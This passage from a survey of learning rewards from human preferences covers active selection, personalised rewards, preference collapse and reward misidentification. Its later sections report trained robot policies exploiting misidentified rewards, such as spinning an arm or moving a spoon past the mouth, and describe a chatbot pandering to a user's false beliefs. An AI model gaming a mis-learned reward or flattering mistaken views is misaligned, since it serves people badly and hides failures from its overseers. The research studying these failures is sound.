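| Two candidates for the best response | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One likely to be best and one likely to be worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| A large model's response and a small model's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

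The second and third rules come from earlier research on active learning, and both did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Melikidze and colleagues explain that searching for the best response leads to comparisons between two strong answers, which give the model little to learn from. Their own rules, in the fourth and fifth rows, select pairs with a large gap between the answers. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen this way produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

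Large gaps help even though a predictable answer carries little information under the Bradley–Terry model. Part of the reason may be that in direct fine-tuning a pair also serves as an example of what to write and what to avoid. The fourth rule also selects pairs whose gaps could be large given the uncertainty, so some of the answers are still surprising.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the model in training wrote all the candidate responses. The active method chose the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, and then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted gap. Its win rates were about the same as with random pairs, or lower, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help in one fragile case, which was training Gemma-2B, a small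 Google model, to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities, with average losses of 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges, while active selection kept the average change within half a point. The study covers only one active method and uses AI judges, so it can't rule out that a different method would do better.

For robot control, the most careful test is *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published in September 2026. It compares five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks. Each learner started with eight labelled pairs and then received answers to 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. With simulated answers, choosing questions by information gain clearly helped an ensemble of five networks. The paper's own method, which tracks uncertainty along 200 directions in the network's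 weights and updates it after each answer, gained almost nothing from choosing questions this way. But on average it learned faster from random questions than the ensemble did from chosen ones, so a better way of fitting the reward helped more than better questions did.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with real answers from crowd workers. None of the five methods did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. The researchers suggest that the workers wanted different things, and that the methods assumed a single set of preferences.

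### Why the results differ

How much it helps to select comparisons probably depends most on how much of the pool is worth asking about. In the previous section, estimating the weight on wet floors took 40,000 random comparisons because only one in 100 involved a wet floor. An algorithm that picked only those would need 400. If half of the comparisons involved wet floors, the best possible selection would only halve the number needed. Similarly, Oh and colleagues argue that when a language model writes all the candidates itself, nearly any pair is relevant to what it does next, and random pairs are varied enough.

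This may also explain why choosing large gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues. Responses from 30 models of very different abilities include some excellent and some terrible ones, whereas responses from a single model are more alike, so there are fewer large gaps to find.

Conflicting answers are another plausible cause. If the day nurses prefer one trip and the night nurses prefer the other, more answers won't settle the question, but the predictions of an ensemble may still differ, so the algorithm may keep choosing it. This can't be the full explanation, because HH-RLHF also contains the choices of many people, and Zhao and Jun still beat random selection there. But they had good features from a pretrained language model, while the robot experiments trained small networks almost from scratch. Poor features may make it impossible to identify the informative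 questions.

A faster-learning reward model may not lead to a better policy either. In the 12 robot tasks, the methods differed clearly in how well they predicted choices, but the policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well.

For the hospital, active selection makes sense if most recorded trips are routine and the important events are rare. Trying it adds little expense when the main expense is a person's time. The engineers should still test the reward model on randomly chosen comparisons of the trained robot's trips, because the actively selected comparisons are unusually hard and don't represent the robot's typical trips.

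### Learning features before asking anyone

A reward model with fewer features needs fewer comparisons, as long as the features are the right ones. Unlabelled recordings can supply these features, because a network that learns to predict what people do next has to represent much of what is happening in the recordings. Such recordings are also usually far more plentiful than labels.

Jelley, Cao and colleagues tried this in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for the Xbox (*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, 2024). At the start of a match, players run across an island to one of three pads that launch them into the main area. The researchers wanted an agent that always used one particular pad. The agent's only input was the screen, and it never reached a pad by acting at random.

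They first trained a network of 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play. The resulting agent reached one of the pads in 56% of its attempts. After further training on 300 good recordings, 100 for each pad, it reached a pad in 89% of its attempts and reached each of the three about equally often.

They then built a reward model on top of the agent's own features. A program supplied the preferences. It ranked attempts that reached the chosen pad above those that reached either of the other two, and ranked reaching any pad above reaching none. It broke ties in favour of shorter trips. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the program on more than 90% of pairs of new attempts. As a control, the team trained an otherwise equivalent reward model on random features of the screen. It was less accurate at every dataset size, and its results varied widely from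 run to run. This is the best evidence that the first model's accuracy came from the pretraining.

The 100 comparisons were far from independent, because the team compared every attempt in a set with every other, and 15 attempts are enough to make 105 pairs. A person could therefore have supplied the same information by ranking about 15 clips. Jelley and colleagues estimate that labelling the comparisons would take less than an hour. Real people would make some mistakes, however, and judging which pad an agent reached is easy compared with judging most of what people care about.

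An accurate reward model was also not enough to train the agent. After about a day of play with the learned reward, the agent reached the left pad consistently, even when the reward model had seen only 100 comparisons. The success rate for the right pad, which should have been equally hard, reached only about 40%. Only 1% of the successful trips to the right pad began from the starting points on the right-hand side. The 300 recordings had made the agent more competent but its behaviour less varied, so from those points it almost never went right by chance and almost never received the reward for doing so.

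To fix this, they used the reward model to score existing recordings of the agent's earlier attempts, kept the best 20%, and trained the agent to imitate those before it began practising. It then learned to reach the right pad as well. An engineer with an offline dataset could do the same, although the agent's later practice took place in the live game, not on a fixed record.

The method assumes that features that help predict people's actions also describe what people care about. For the tray robot, a network trained on porters' driving would probably represent trolleys and doorways well, because porters steer around them. It might not represent how loudly the robot's wheels rattle, because the noise has no effect on how a porter drives. If the patients want quiet, a reward model whose features are fixed and leave out noise can't learn this from any number of comparisons. Training the features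 further on the comparisons could fix this, but that takes more labels.

### Searching a space of ready-made policies

Pretraining can prepare the policies as well as the features. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) start from a method that uses unlabelled data to learn how to pursue many different goals. The labels are then needed only to identify which goal the person has in mind.

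The pretraining produces two functions. The backward function B describes each state-action pair by a vector, typically a few hundred numbers long. The forward function F predicts which state-action pairs the agent will reach later under each of a family of policies, where each policy has its own vector **z**. The product of F and B estimates how much future time a policy will spend in each state-action pair, with later time counting for less. If the reward of a state-action pair is a weighted sum of the numbers in its B vector, then the value of an action *a* in state *s* is F(*s*, *a*, **z**) · **z**. For any **z**, the agent can act immediately by choosing the action with the highest value.

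To find the right **z** from comparisons, Yang and colleagues average the B vectors over each segment. When the numbers in B are scaled so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, which the pretraining encourages, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(**z** · (B₁ − B₂)).

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The preferred segment averages (0.8, 0.1) and the rejected one (0.2, 0.5), so the difference is (0.6, −0.4). The direction **z** = (1, 2) gives the person's actual choice a probability of 45%, and **z** = (2, −1) gives it 83%. Fitting moves **z** towards directions like the second. This is the logistic regression from the tray-robot example with different features, and the search can't get stuck in a false optimum.

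Yang and colleagues describe this as doing without a reward model. They train no separate network for it, but their derivation shows that each **z** corresponds to a linear reward on the B vectors. The gain comes from restricting the reward to a small space in which the agent has already learned to act. On two tasks with a simulated walker, they also tried an ordinary reward model without this restriction, fitting it to the comparisons and using it to compute **z**. The predicted rewards clustered around the middle of the range whatever the true reward was, and the resulting policies did much worse than those based on the true reward.

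Searching for **z** alone also has limits, because pretraining happened before the task was known. The best **z** can lie far from the vectors of the segments that people preferred. The full method therefore uses the same comparisons to adjust F and B along with **z**. Yang and colleagues report that it beat existing offline methods on simulated walking, navigation and robot-hand tasks, matched or exceeded them with substantially fewer labels, and still performed well when some labels were wrong.

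This method relies more heavily on the unlabelled record than Jelley and colleagues' method. The record has to cover the behaviour the person wants, and the space has to contain a reward close to the true one. Yang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the space, so the problem of coverage from the previous section remains. With only a few hundred numbers to describe each situation, pretraining will also tend to drop distinctions that have little effect on where the agent goes, possibly including whether the soup has spilled.

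### Comparisons that nobody made

Engineers can also create comparisons without asking anyone, most simply from a record of which attempts succeeded. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* includes a test on real robot arms that moved objects such as blocks and toy food. The researchers paired each successful attempt with every failed one and labelled the success as preferred, so ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. The labels assume that any success is better than any failure, which is reasonable for putting a block in a bowl. They contain no information about which of two successes is better, so a reward model trained on them may give a careful delivery and a reckless but successful one the same score.

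The last rule in Melikidze and colleagues' results makes a bolder assumption. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and labels the larger model's response as better without checking. This rule gave the largest gain of the nine for fine-tuning with DPO, but its advantage disappeared with two other training methods. Its pairs were also far worse for training a reward model than random pairs labelled by a judge. Pukdee and colleagues' analysis implies that a score learned from such pairs describes how the two models differ. That difference is useful to imitate, but it is a poor guide to the quality of responses from other sources.

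A third approach makes new pairs by altering real ones. A language model represents each response internally as a vector of a few thousand numbers. Engineers can slightly shift the vectors of a preferred and a rejected response, keep the original label, and train the reward model on the new pair. This takes much less work than generating new text and having someone judge it. The method assumes that a small shift doesn't change which response people prefer.

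The tray robot shows how this can create false confidence. The nurse compared two equally fast trips and preferred the safer one. That single comparison gave a weight of 1.63 on near-collisions and a predicted probability of 84% for her choice. We can replace it with ten altered copies that all keep her label, making the safer trip a minute faster in five and a minute slower in the other five. The weight then rises to 3.36 and the predicted probability to 97%, although she has still answered only one question.

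The effect on minutes is worse. Their weight is still zero, but its standard deviation in a Bayesian fit, by the Laplace approximation, falls from 3.2 to about 1.5. The copies look like evidence that the nurse doesn't care about a minute more or less, though nobody has asked her. An active learner would be less likely to ask about minutes, and a pessimistic policy would be less cautious about them. Altered pairs can stop a large network from reacting to meaningless details, but engineers should not count them as extra answers when estimating uncertainty.

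### Adding demonstrations

Demonstrations are real evidence from people, and they can fill gaps that comparisons leave. As explained earlier, Li and colleagues fit a single reward to both by adding their log-likelihoods. We can do the same for the tray robot, using the earlier example. The porter demonstrates a trip that saves four minutes with no near-collision, passing over both a trip that saves six minutes with one near-collision and a slow, safe trip that saves no time. We count the demonstration as much as the nurse's comparison and keep the same penalty on large weights.

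| Evidence | Weight on minutes saved | Penalty for a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's comparison | 0 | 1.63 |
| The porter's demonstration | 0.44 | 2.07 |
| Both | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| Both, but the engineers forget that he could have driven slowly | −0.74 | 1.79 |
| The same mistake, plus a second comparison about minutes | 0.53 | 2.56 |

The reward fitted to both kinds of evidence is higher for punctual and safe behaviour, and it penalises a near-collision as much as a delay of about five minutes.

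The fourth row shows the risk of using a wrong list of alternatives. The weight on minutes saved turns negative, so a robot trained on this reward would try to be late. The nurse's comparison can't correct this because both of her trips took the same time.

The weight given to each source also matters. A hospital might have 500 recorded trips by porters and 12 answers from nurses. If every trip and every answer counts equally, the porters' habits will dominate, including any that the nurses would object to. Giving the demonstrations less weight reduces this problem, but someone has to choose the weight, and the porters and nurses may want different things.

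Using the sources one after the other avoids part of this problem. Jelley and colleagues used recorded play to give the agent skills and the reward model features, but left the choice of pad entirely to the comparisons. This works best when the demonstrators are competent but want something different from the person who gives the comparisons. When they want the same thing, keeping the demonstrators' choices out of the reward throws away information.

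In the last row of the table, the engineers still have the wrong list of alternatives, but they also ask the nurse to compare two safe trips. She prefers the one that saves four minutes to the one that saves none. This one answer moves the weight on minutes from −0.74 to 0.53, close to what the correct list gave.

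## Can a reward be learned for one person from a few dozen choices?

A few dozen choices are enough to adapt a shared reward to one person, but the benefit measured on real people is small. In the best test so far, the adapted rewards predicted choices about one percentage point better than a single reward for everyone. Gains are much larger for simulated people whose preferences differ sharply. Learning a reward from one person's data alone is realistic only when the reward is very simple, like the exoskeleton's six-weight reward.

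### What pooling does when people disagree

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. If we pool their choices, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of short answers. One person who chose short answers 70% of the time would produce the same gap, so we can't tell from the fitted reward that there are two groups. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call this preference collapse in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

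The usual KL penalty reduces the collapse but doesn't solve the problem. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy writes short answers 70% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it does so 99.98% of the time. The 70% policy picks the length at random, without knowing who is asking, so people would get the length they prefer 58% of the time, compared with 70% if every answer were short.

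Pooling can also favour an option that few people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups who read summaries. We calculated the last row of the table from the paper's rewards.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for people who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for people who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
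| Reward for people who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

A pooled reward model ranks medium summaries first, even though they have the lowest average reward, because it ranks options by how often they win (their Borda count). Someone chooses the better option 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and only 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. Strong preferences therefore influence the ranking less than their size would justify. *The Sign Estimator* also describes this distortion.

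As in the earlier preference-cycle example, the pooled ranking depends on which options people compare, however much data there is. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 306 of them, they could change the pooled ranking just by changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it is not even clear whether the standard methods satisfy users on average.

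### What anonymous choices leave hidden

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that it is impossible in general to recover the groups from the pooled data and fit a reward to each when each anonymous person makes one choice between two options. Their result assumes linear rewards with known features and holds even with infinitely many people.

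The proof is a single example. Suppose half the people have some set of weights, and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed. The second half rejects each option with the same probability that the first half chooses it, so every pair of options splits 50–50. A population divided over length would therefore produce the same data as one divided over politeness, or one in which nobody cares about either.

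Asking each person to pick the best of three options can tell these populations apart. If half the people have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for short, medium and long answers, and the other half have the reverse, people still split evenly on every pair. But when they see all three answers, only 12% choose the medium one, whereas 33% would choose it if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometric theorem to show that one such choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights, given infinitely many people and enough variety in the options.

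However, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise choices almost always identify the groups' rewards if there are exactly two groups, each follows the Bradley–Terry model, and people compare at least five items. "Almost always" excludes special cases such as the mirror-image groups above. The theorem also assumes that we know the exact share of people who prefer each item in every pair, which a small dataset can't provide. Even a perfect description of the groups would not reveal which group a new user belongs to.

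Before personalising a reward, it helps to know whether people's preferences really differ. A 50–50 vote might come from two groups with firm and opposite views, from people who all answer inconsistently, or from people who see no difference but have to pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, but that allowing "no preference" as an answer and asking some people the same question twice can.

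In the 70–30 example, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time. If people also give a different answer 42% of the time when asked the same question again, there are no lasting differences between them to learn. If they always repeat their first answer, all of the disagreement is lasting, and personal rewards could help. The method assumes that people don't base their second answer on their memory of the first, so it's better to leave some time between the two.

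### Why a few choices might be enough

A person's first few choices tell us much more if we already know how people tend to differ. Suppose that 70% of people like short answers, 30% like long ones, and everyone picks the length they like 90% of the time. After a new user chooses one long answer, the probability that she likes long answers rises from 30% to 79%, and after a second it rises to 97%. Without that knowledge of how people differ, her choices could equally reflect the answers' tone, detail or layout.

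Most personal reward models try to learn this shared structure from other people. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, published a method in January 2026 called Meta Reward Modeling. It gives each person the reward

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. The two base rewards, φ₁ and φ₂, are the same for everyone, and only the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are personal. The base rewards take their inputs from a pretrained reward model. Training looks for a starting point from which the weights can adapt quickly, an approach known as meta-learning:

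1. Give every person the same starting weights.
2. For one person, adjust the weights by a single step to fit a tenth of that person's training choices better.
3. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict the person's remaining training choices.
4. Change the shared starting weights and the base rewards so that the predictions in step 3 would have been better. People whose choices are hard to predict count for more.
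5. Repeat with other people.

For a new user, the system only has to adjust the two weights. Cai and colleagues tried more than two base rewards but saw no noticeable improvement.

### How much it gains with real people

The method was tested on two collections of real choices. PRISM contains conversations between people and chatbots, and the experiments used 1,287 participants with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR contains comparisons of summaries by 40 annotators. The model was trained on half the people and tested on the other half. In PRISM, each person in the test half supplied about three conversations for adaptation and three for testing. In Reddit TLDR, each person in the training half supplied 100 comparisons, and each person in the test half supplied 50 for adaptation.

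| Method | New people in PRISM | New people in Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, not trained on these data | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| One pooled reward | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Past choices as context (GPO) | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| Personal weights without meta-learning (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

Personalising added 0.7 points to the pooled reward's accuracy on PRISM and 1.2 points on Reddit TLDR. That is one more correct prediction in every 140 or so comparisons for PRISM, and one in about 80 for Reddit TLDR. Most of the improvement over the pretrained model came from training a single pooled reward on the same kind of data. (Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% and 69.6%, but those versions use a newer pretrained model than the pooled reward did, so they overstate what personalising achieved.)

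The learned starting point matters most when a person has given very little feedback. Without it, the method scored 63.1% on new people in PRISM, worse than ignoring individual differences. With 50 comparisons per person, LoRe without meta-learning beat the pooled reward.

An average gain of one point could still hide large gains for people with unusual tastes. Among people in PRISM, Cai and colleagues found an accuracy of 38% for the worst-predicted tenth, 44% for the bottom fifth and 53% for the bottom half, and other methods did worse. Chance could explain these figures, so they don't show that these people have unusual preferences that the model gets backwards. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for everyone, and each person had ten test comparisons, the same three groups would score about 37%, 44% and 53%.

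Personal rewards are generally hard to evaluate for one person. With ten test comparisons, the standard error of a reward's accuracy on that person's choices is about 15 percentage points, and with 50 it is still nearly 7. A company could show that personalising rewards helps its users on average, but could rarely show that it helps a particular user.

### Past choices as context

An even simpler method is to put a person's past choices in the prompt, marked "chosen" and "rejected", and let a language model infer what the person likes. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether reward models trained this way use those marks. They swapped the marks without changing the text, and counted only cases where the original prediction was correct and the swap should have reversed it. On average, 86% of these predictions stayed the same.

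The models did use the past choices. In one experiment, a model reached 97% accuracy on its training data with them and 48% without them. But on new prompts it scored only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a person had asked before. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the marks did not reliably help, and in one of two tests it made the models less responsive to them.

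One method briefly trains the reward model on the person's past choices at the time of use. The network represents each response as a list of numbers. For each past choice, the method subtracts the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's. It multiplies the difference by a fixed direction and a step size, then adds the result to a small set of weights. A new response then gains reward if it resembles the chosen responses more than the rejected ones.

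Suppose the chosen response is (0.2, 0.9) and the rejected one is (0.8, 0.3), so the difference is (−0.6, 0.6). A new response of (0.1, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.42 with this difference, so its reward rises. For (0.9, 0.2) the dot product is −0.42, so its reward falls. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses both changes exactly. Because the update is a simple formula, it takes much less computation than ordinary fine-tuning for each user. When Wang and colleagues repeated the swapping test, 78% of the new method's predictions reversed, compared with 14% when the past choices were only in the prompt.

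The table shows accuracy on new prompts for a model with 1 billion parameters, given four past choices per person.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | 120 varied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Brief training on past choices | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

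These gains are far larger than those on PRISM, but all the users were simulated. In the first column, one type always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. The pooled reward does no better than guessing, as we would expect if the two types disagree about most of the test pairs. Meta Reward Modeling gains 21 points over pooling here and less than one on PRISM, probably partly because real people agree with each other more often than these users do and partly because they are less consistent. Wang and colleagues used models of only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and much larger models may be better at using past choices in a prompt.

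### Learning from what a person has written

Some people have written hundreds of headlines, posts or reviews but have never compared two responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses such texts in place of preference labels. A 7-billion-parameter language model receives a few examples or a summary of the person's history and writes 64 candidate responses. A small network then scores each candidate using the language model's internal representations of the request, the history and the response. The network learns to predict the word overlap between the candidate and what the person actually wrote.

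This resembles learning from demonstrations, with the person's text as the demonstration and the candidates as the alternatives. It avoids fitting separate parameters for each user. Across nine datasets, the small network chose candidates closer to the person's own text than four general-purpose reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did. With 64 candidates, the best of those four achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement from a perfect choice.

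A longer history usually helped. For tweets, the overlap score rose from 0.41 for people with fewer than 10 past items to 0.45 for those with 50 to 99. But for news headlines, the score fell from 0.20 to 0.14 once people had 100 or more past items.

The method's main weakness is that it defines success as matching a person's wording. Ma and colleagues also checked the results with a second measure, but it too counts overlapping words, and they leave a human study of style for later. Matching wording is a sensible aim for a tool that drafts headlines in a person's voice, but not for someone who wants help writing better headlines.

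### Is the person better served?

None of these three studies shows that people were happier with what they got. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they never trained a chatbot on their personal rewards or asked people to judge its responses. Better prediction of choices is only indirect evidence of satisfaction, since a small gain in accuracy could come from pairs where the person hardly preferred one response to the other.

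A personal reward could also serve someone badly by accurately predicting their mistaken choices. Suppose a user believes a false claim about vaccines and regularly prefers answers that agree with it. A reward fitted to those choices will favour agreement, and a chatbot trained on it will pander to the user. Pooling choices from many people gives some protection, because other people's choices can outweigh the error, but it doesn't help with mistakes that most people share. Cai and colleagues warn that personal rewards may reinforce people's biases, and that rewards learned from a few choices may be easier for a policy to exploit. They also raise privacy concerns, since a personal reward records what someone likes.

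There are therefore good reasons to keep parts of the reward the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Where groups of people have different preferences, they favour maximising the average reward across the groups. That average can't be learned from anonymous choices, but just knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a better approximation. They add that how much weight each group should get is a social and political question as well as a technical one.

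A sensible compromise is to let the reward vary between people only for qualities such as length, tone and layout, and to use a shared reward for accuracy and safety. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model, although their own system does not include one. Whether a personal reward is appropriate also depends on who bears the consequences. An exoskeleton's wearer feels every change in its assistance, so fitting the reward to the wearer makes sense. If one nurse cares less than her colleagues about near-collisions, the tray robot should not drive faster on her shifts, because the patients in the corridor would bear the risk.

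## Why can a reward that predicts choices well still be wrong?

A reward can predict choices well and still be wrong if two features are correlated in the data but people cared about only one of them. The learned reward may favour the other feature, and held-out comparisons from the same data won't expose the mistake because the features are correlated there too. When an agent optimises that reward, it can increase the favoured feature without increasing the one people cared about. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where the learned reward has a low error on held-out choices but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward.

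### How the wrong feature earns weight

Suppose the tray robot has a warning horn and hooted more on its safe trips. A nurse compares two equally fast trips and prefers the one without a near-collision, which also had one more hoot. She doesn't care about the horn, but the trips differ in both respects, so the fit attributes her choice equally to each. With the same regularisation as in earlier examples, a near-collision gets a penalty of 1.06 and a hoot gets a bonus of 1.06. This reward gives her choice a probability of 89%, up from 84% without the horn as a feature. More answers about trips like these would increase both weights but keep them equal.

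The robot can't have fewer than zero near-collisions, but there is no limit on how often it can hoot. Under this reward, a trip with three near-collisions and 50 hoots scores about 50 points more than a silent trip with no near-collisions.

One comparison that separates the features would help a great deal. If the nurse also compares two safe trips and prefers the one with one fewer hoot, the weight on hoots falls from 1.06 to −0.85 and the penalty for a near-collision rises to 2.15.

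The misleading feature can also be a relevant one in the wrong form. One of Tien and colleagues' simulated robots had to feed a person with a spoon, and the true reward was higher the closer the spoon was to the mouth. In nearly all the recorded trajectories, the spoon approached from the front. On that side, the distance to the mouth shrinks as the spoon's signed position increases, but the signed position keeps increasing as the spoon moves towards the head and beyond. The learned reward followed the signed position. The table illustrates the difference with our own numbers and leaves out the other parts of the reward.

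| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm past the mouth, behind the head | −15 | 15 |

The learned reward correctly ranks every pair of spoon positions in front of the person's face, but a robot that maximises it moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

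### Three tasks with plenty of data

Tien and colleagues wanted to rule out a shortage of data as the explanation, so they used far more comparisons than most robot projects could collect. They recorded 324 trajectories from an expert policy, varying the share of random actions from 0% to 100%. A program labelled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. The reward model's inputs contained enough information to compute the true reward. They tested the model on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

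| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, trained on the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. In the recorded data, fast movement coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. Spinning was far faster than any movement in the recorded data, so the bonus became large. Yet the same reward correctly ranked a recorded trajectory in which the arm reached the target above one in which it folded up. In the scratching task, the learned reward gave a bonus for turning two of the arm's joints, so the robot waved the end of its arm in a circle near the itch.

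High test accuracy was probably easy to achieve because the data mixed expert behaviour with random actions, and many features can distinguish the two without describing the goal.

The team repeated the experiment with 780 and 7,140 comparisons. Feeding improved with more data, from 6% success to 44% and then 60%, but reaching never got above 10%, and scratching never above about 1%. For a simulated running robot, the model learned the wrong reward from 780 comparisons, despite a validation accuracy of 97%, but a roughly correct one from the larger sets. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs. A small dataset therefore causes errors that more data can fix, in addition to the errors that remain when data are plentiful. The 780 comparisons also came from only 40 trajectories,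 which leaves few examples where misleading features vary independently of the real causes.

### What makes misidentification more likely

Irrelevant inputs gave the reward model more ways to be wrong. In the reaching task, removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the policy, and each one left in made the policy worse. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, also affects the true reward.

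When one simulated user followed the Bradley–Terry model and mislabelled only about 3% of the pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policy was far worse. Adding more comparisons from this user seemed to make it worse still. In the experiments on chatbot data described earlier, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy often held up even when they swapped 30% of the labels. That is not very reassuring, because Tien and colleagues' result shows that accuracy can stay high while the policy gets worse.

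Learned rewards were also worse when the reward model could not observe something that influenced the choices. In the feeding task, when the reward model could not observe the food, the trained robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model had all the relevant inputs, the robot succeeded 97% of the time in the same experiment. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without observing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

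Larger reward models did not reliably help. Only the feeding task with the full dataset improved steadily as the network grew, and larger networks tended to do worse on small datasets. An extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch did help with the scratching task. In principle, the network could have learned to infer this from positions and forces, but it didn't, even with more data and capacity.

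Christiano and colleagues recommended collecting feedback throughout training. Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, added labelled comparisons with the older trajectories, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the policy was still poor. New data may need to be chosen more carefully, or the updates may have been too small to undo what the reward model had learned.

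### Choosing comparisons that separate the features

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to choose the data better. They built six small grid worlds with misleading clues. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal with a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. But a reward for calm water teaches an agent to stand still anywhere. In the other three, the clue is a position or colour that is right in 90% of the training worlds. For example, most of the keys the agent should fetch are yellow.

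Their remedy combines active selection with a complete ranking:

1. Choose the recorded trajectory whose place in the ranking should reveal most about the reward model's weights.
2. Ask a person to compare it with trajectories already in the ranking, narrowing down its place with each answer.
3. Insert it, and derive its comparison with every other trajectory in the ranking.
4. Train the reward model again and repeat until the budget runs out.

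We calculate that ranking 20 trips this way takes at most 69 answers and produces 190 comparisons. Trajectories in which the clue appears without the goal, or the goal without the clue, should be good choices in step 1, because rewards based on different features score them differently.

| Task | Standard method | Pairs chosen by information gain | Chosen trajectories in a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
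| Empty room, with water | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Lava, with water | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door, usually in the upper wall | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The figures are average true rewards over five runs. Most of the difference comes from how often a run learned the misleading goal outright. On the lava task with water, the results had a standard deviation of 12.8 with the standard method and 2.0 with the new one.

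Chen and colleagues say their statistical evidence is not particularly strong, which is fair for five runs. Their simulated answers also contained little noise. With real people, one wrong answer could put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many wrong comparisons. The method also can't help if the clue appears in the record exactly when the goal is met. If the tray robot hooted on every safe trip and on no other, no choice of recorded trips would show whether the nurses care about hooting or safety.

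### Misleading features in language-model rewards

Reward models for chatbots also reward features that merely accompany good answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, including the one that led a public ranking at the time. That model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project described earlier, which used 26 million checked preference pairs, so careful, large-scale labelling had not removed the problem.

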